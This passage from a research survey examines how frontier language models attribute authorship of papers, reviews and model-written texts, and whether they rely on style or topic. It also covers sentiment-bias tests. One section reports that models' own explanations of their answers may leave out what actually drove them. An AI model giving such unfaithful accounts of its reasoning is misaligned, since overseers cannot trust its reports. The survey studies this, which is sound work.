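On papers, Opus 5.5 lost only a tenth of its accuracy and Argon about a fifth, so a paper's content, including its citations, was usually enough to identify the author. Both models lost more than 60% of their accuracy on the private reviews, which six researchers contributed from their own files. Most of their success on the reviews seems to have depended on wording.

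The private reviews come from so few people that one or two distinctive writers could account for much of the loss. Rewriting may also remove small factual clues along with the style, and it adds a new style that could mislead a model. Each model rarely named the right person for public reviews that Pangram had labelled AI-written.

LUAR, the authorship network described earlier, lost about nine tenths of its score on paraphrased Reddit comments, while Opus 5.5 and Argon lost less than two fifths of theirs. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different paraphrasing programs and measures. But it suggests that frontier models can rely more on content when the wording changes, perhaps because they know more about the people and subjects involved.

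### Different writers on the same topics

Topic doesn't help identify a writer when every writer gets the same assignment. Desai and colleagues took stories, news articles and opinion pieces that 34 models from 11 companies had written from the same 75 prompts, and asked other models which company's model had written each text. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon named the right company for more than 97% of the texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for at most 35% of the texts by models from the other eight companies.

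Much of the evidence the frontier models cited was plainly stylistic. They associated Claude with spaces around dashes, GPT with a missing comma before the last item of a list, and Gemini with a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. They also cited choices of content, such as Gemini's tendency to invent sources for its news articles.

The researchers checked these attributions against Burrows's Delta, computed from the 150 most common words and 16 measures of punctuation, sentences and formatting. Among models from the other eight companies, the closer a model's writing was to Claude's relative to GPT's on this measure, the more often the detectors attributed it to Claude, with a rank correlation of 0.85. This is good evidence that frontier models respond to style, because the result doesn't depend on the models' explanations of their own judgments. But it only covers cases where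 topic is no help, and the models may still rely on topic when it is useful.

### What correct and incorrect explanations mention

Desai and colleagues also looked at which kinds of evidence went with correct answers. GPT-6.1 Sol sorted the explanations for 5,000 of the ICML reviews into 77 themes, with nine or ten per explanation. Fable 5.2 was right more often when it cited technical reasoning or references to prior work, and less often when it commented on structure (a correlation of −0.36).

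"Structure" here covers the format of a peer review, its rating fields, the standard wording of the form and traces of the reviewing website. None of these is a habit of the reviewer, so the result may not mean that content is a better guide than style. A model may mention these features when it has found nothing better. Fable 5.2 correctly named none of the reviewers whose names it had rated as completely unfamiliar, compared with 76% of those it had rated as most familiar. For an unfamiliar reviewer, it will probably give both a wrong name and a list of generic remarks, without the remarks causing the mistake.

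Such correlations seem to have misled Opus 5.5 in another part of the study. When judging whether a person or an AI had written a text, it sometimes argued from a date in the text that the text was older than language models. On texts in which an AI had written up a person's ideas, its accuracy about who wrote the prose was 80.3% overall but 35.4% when it made this argument.

Desai and colleagues then changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. At most four of Opus 5.5's 190 verdicts about the prose changed, and at most four about the ideas, which is no more than when the researchers repeated the same prompt. The dates it cited were therefore rarely decisive, at least in these documents. The same edit changed 30 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's verdicts about who had the ideas. The researchers report no similar edit for technical reasoning or references to prior work, so it is uncertain whether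 those clues led to the correct names.

### Can a model's own account be trusted?

The evidence in these lists is the model's own account of its answer, and it may not reflect how the model reached that answer. Desai and colleagues tested two other properties, stability and accuracy. When Opus 5.5 judged the same text again, it cited largely the same evidence, with a matching score of 0.93 out of 1. The score between Opus 5.5 and Argon was 0.85. To test accuracy, Argon checked 5,414 factual claims from the explanations with a web search and found support for 96% of them.

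A stable, accurate list can still leave out what determined the answer. A model might respond to a reviewer's phrasing but always cite the reviewer's field, which is easier to describe. Writing the list does affect some answers. GPT-6.1 Sol became more than 10 points better at recognizing human ideas in AI-written prose when the prompt asked for explanations, but that gain does not show which items on the list mattered.

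Other researchers have tested the faithfulness of such self-explanations, though mostly on other tasks. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked models whether two database records described the same thing. It compared the fields each model rated most important with the fields the model changed when asked to edit the records so that its answer would reverse. The two sets overlapped little for ChatGPT-5, even less for Llama 3.1, and more for Claude 4.6. Where the sets differ, at least one of them doesn't fully show what the model used.

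In that study, a model also described how it scored the fields. It gave positive scores to fields on which the records disagreed and negative scores to fields on which they agreed, and ranked them by how well such fields generally tell records apart. A model could follow this rule using general knowledge, without access to how it had reached its answer. It could likewise produce a convincing list of stylistic evidence from general knowledge of what experts look for.

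*Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) is closer to style, since it uses sentiment as an example. A language model names the key words behind a classification, and the researchers check whether replacing only those words changes the decision. They conclude that asking the model to consider counterfactual edits can help it find the words that matter. The check is slightly flawed because the model that made the replacements occasionally changed other words too.

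Faithfulness also depends on how developers train and store a model. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that training models on one-word explanations made a larger share of their explanations faithful, even when the models could later use several words. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) tested quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely. On average, quantization made the word-importance scores that models gave for their own answers less faithful, and the drop was larger for smaller models.

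These tests, like Kalyvas and colleagues' editing test on film reviews, mostly measure whether the words a model lists affect its answer. They can't rule out that topic words the model didn't list also affected the answer.

### Telling a model to ignore topic

The simplest way to stop an instruction-following model from relying on topic is to tell it to ignore topic. Römisch, Gorovaia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Better Call Claude*, where the model had to mark each change of author in Reddit discussions split into sentences. Their prompt told it to disregard topic and content and to consider features such as modal verbs, punctuation, rare words and misspellings.

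Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the four models tested, had an F1 score of 0.86 on the easy set, 0.82 on the medium set and 0.66 on the hard set, compared with about 0.5 for random marking. Neighbouring sentences by different authors in the hard set are often similar in meaning. The model tended to mark a change where two sentences differed in meaning, but the correlation between similarity in meaning and marked changes weakened from −0.21 on the easy set to −0.10 on the hard set. Römisch and colleagues suggest that recent models may be more sensitive to pure style than earlier work had found.

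Their results can also be read less favourably. Accuracy fell by 20 points where meaning was less helpful, and the correlation could have weakened just because the hard texts vary less in topic. The researchers also didn't run the final task without the instruction, so they can't tell whether it made a difference.

Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026), in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, did compare prompts. They tested three small open models on posts by ten bloggers, with three posts to attribute for each. In one experiment, a model first described each blogger's style from a single sample, and the models then matched posts to descriptions. The table shows accuracy averaged over four versions of the matching prompt, where guessing would score 10%:

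| Instruction for writing the description | Mixtral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the writing style | 24.2% | 24.2% | 25.0% |
| The same, but only how the author writes, not what | 19.2% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| The same as the first, with the most distinctive features | 25.0% | 28.3% | 32.5% |

The "how, not what" instruction lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and matching prompt, possibly because the plain descriptions included useful content. But each difference was only one to four posts out of 30, and all the comparisons used the same ten bloggers, so the drop could also be due to chance.

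In a second experiment, the models compared each post with writing samples instead of descriptions. Adding "Do not consider topic differences" to the prompt raised accuracy in two of nine comparisons, lowered it in two and made no difference in five. A longer instruction, like the one Römisch and colleagues used, raised accuracy in three and lowered it in five. These small models may simply be bad at the task. Habib and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang, Chen and Shu in which the longer prompt gave an F1 score of 84% with GPT-4 and 11% with the small open model Mistral.

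Accuracy on ordinary blog posts is also a poor test of whether a model followed an instruction to ignore topic. If bloggers stick to their subjects, a model that ignored topic would be less accurate. A proper test needs texts in which topic misleads. Roussinov and colleagues' genre tests met this condition, and such instructions helped there. In Uluslu and colleagues' native-language tests, however, false clues still misled the models. Instructions can therefore reduce reliance on content but don't reliably remove it.

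A different approach is to give the model the content, so that only the style is left to predict. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, first have a language model rewrite the anonymous text *t* and a candidate's sample *s* in a neutral style. A model then sees both versions of the sample and the neutral version of *t*, and the score is

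score(*t*, *s*) = average of log *P*(next word of *t* | neutral *t*, *s*, neutral *s*)

Suppose the average log-probability of the words in *t* is −1.2 after a sample by author A and −1.5 after one by author B. The words are then about 35% more probable on average (*e*^0.3 ≈ 1.35) after A's sample than after B's, so the method chooses A.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method attributed 71%, 70% and 89% of texts correctly on three fiction datasets. STAR, an embedding model trained on authorship, scored 57%, 63% and 76%. The Llama model doesn't have to explain itself or follow an instruction about topic. Content may still influence the result if the neutral version leaves out details that are in the candidate's sample. The researchers don't claim that a truly neutral style exists.

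### Direct tests on sentiment

The most direct test is still to change the topic and keep the tone. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 news sentences and asked seven language models how positive or negative each sentence was about the person. The label for a sentence such as "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict" should be the same whoever X is.

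They measured inconsistency as the average entropy of the labels:

IC = (*H*(*Y*₁) + *H*(*Y*₂) + … + *H*(*Y*ₘ)) / *m*

Here *m* is the number of sentences, *Y*ᵢ is the set of labels that sentence *i* receives with different names, and *H* is the uncertainty formula used earlier for "horror", extended to three labels. A sentence labeled positive with every name contributes 0 bits, while one labeled positive with 90% of the names and neutral with the rest contributes 0.47 bits.

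All seven models were inconsistent in all six languages tested. They rated the same sentences more positively when the politician named was left-wing or centrist, and more negatively when the politician was right-wing or far-right. Using invented names instead reduced the inconsistency and slightly improved accuracy in most cases. Only the name and matching pronouns changed, so the results are clear evidence that a word identifying the subject can alter a sentiment label.

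Larger models were more accurate but showed stronger political biases. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest this is because larger models absorb more of the patterns in their training data. A model that has more information about a politician has more associations that could affect its answer, so greater ability doesn't necessarily reduce reliance on names. However, the models date from 2024, and famous politicians' names may have a stronger effect than ordinary topic words like "baseball".

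*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) reports a much smaller set of tests, in which changing the subject from "dress" to "Indian dress", or from "fitness" to "exercise", did not alter the sentiment labels. Replacing action verbs caused errors in five of seven cases for GPT-4o and five of eight for Gemini 2.0 Flash, while replacing descriptive words with synonyms caused none. The models seem to have responded more consistently to adjectives than to verbs, but there were too few cases to establish a general pattern.

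Valverde-Rebaza, Rendón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse*, reversed the sentiment of posts about the 2024 Mexican election while keeping their topic. Two small open models lost more accuracy on the rewritten posts than GPT-4.1-mini did. But each model wrote, selected and classified its own rewrites, so an error could mean either that the model had relied on the topic or that it had failed to reverse the sentiment.

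Models can also let style influence their judgments of content. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, found that models reviewing research papers favoured confident wording even when the scientific content was the same. There seem to be no comparable tests of whether large language models judge politeness or formality differently when only the topic changes. The closest evidence comes from tests of embedding models, such as STEB, that set style against content.
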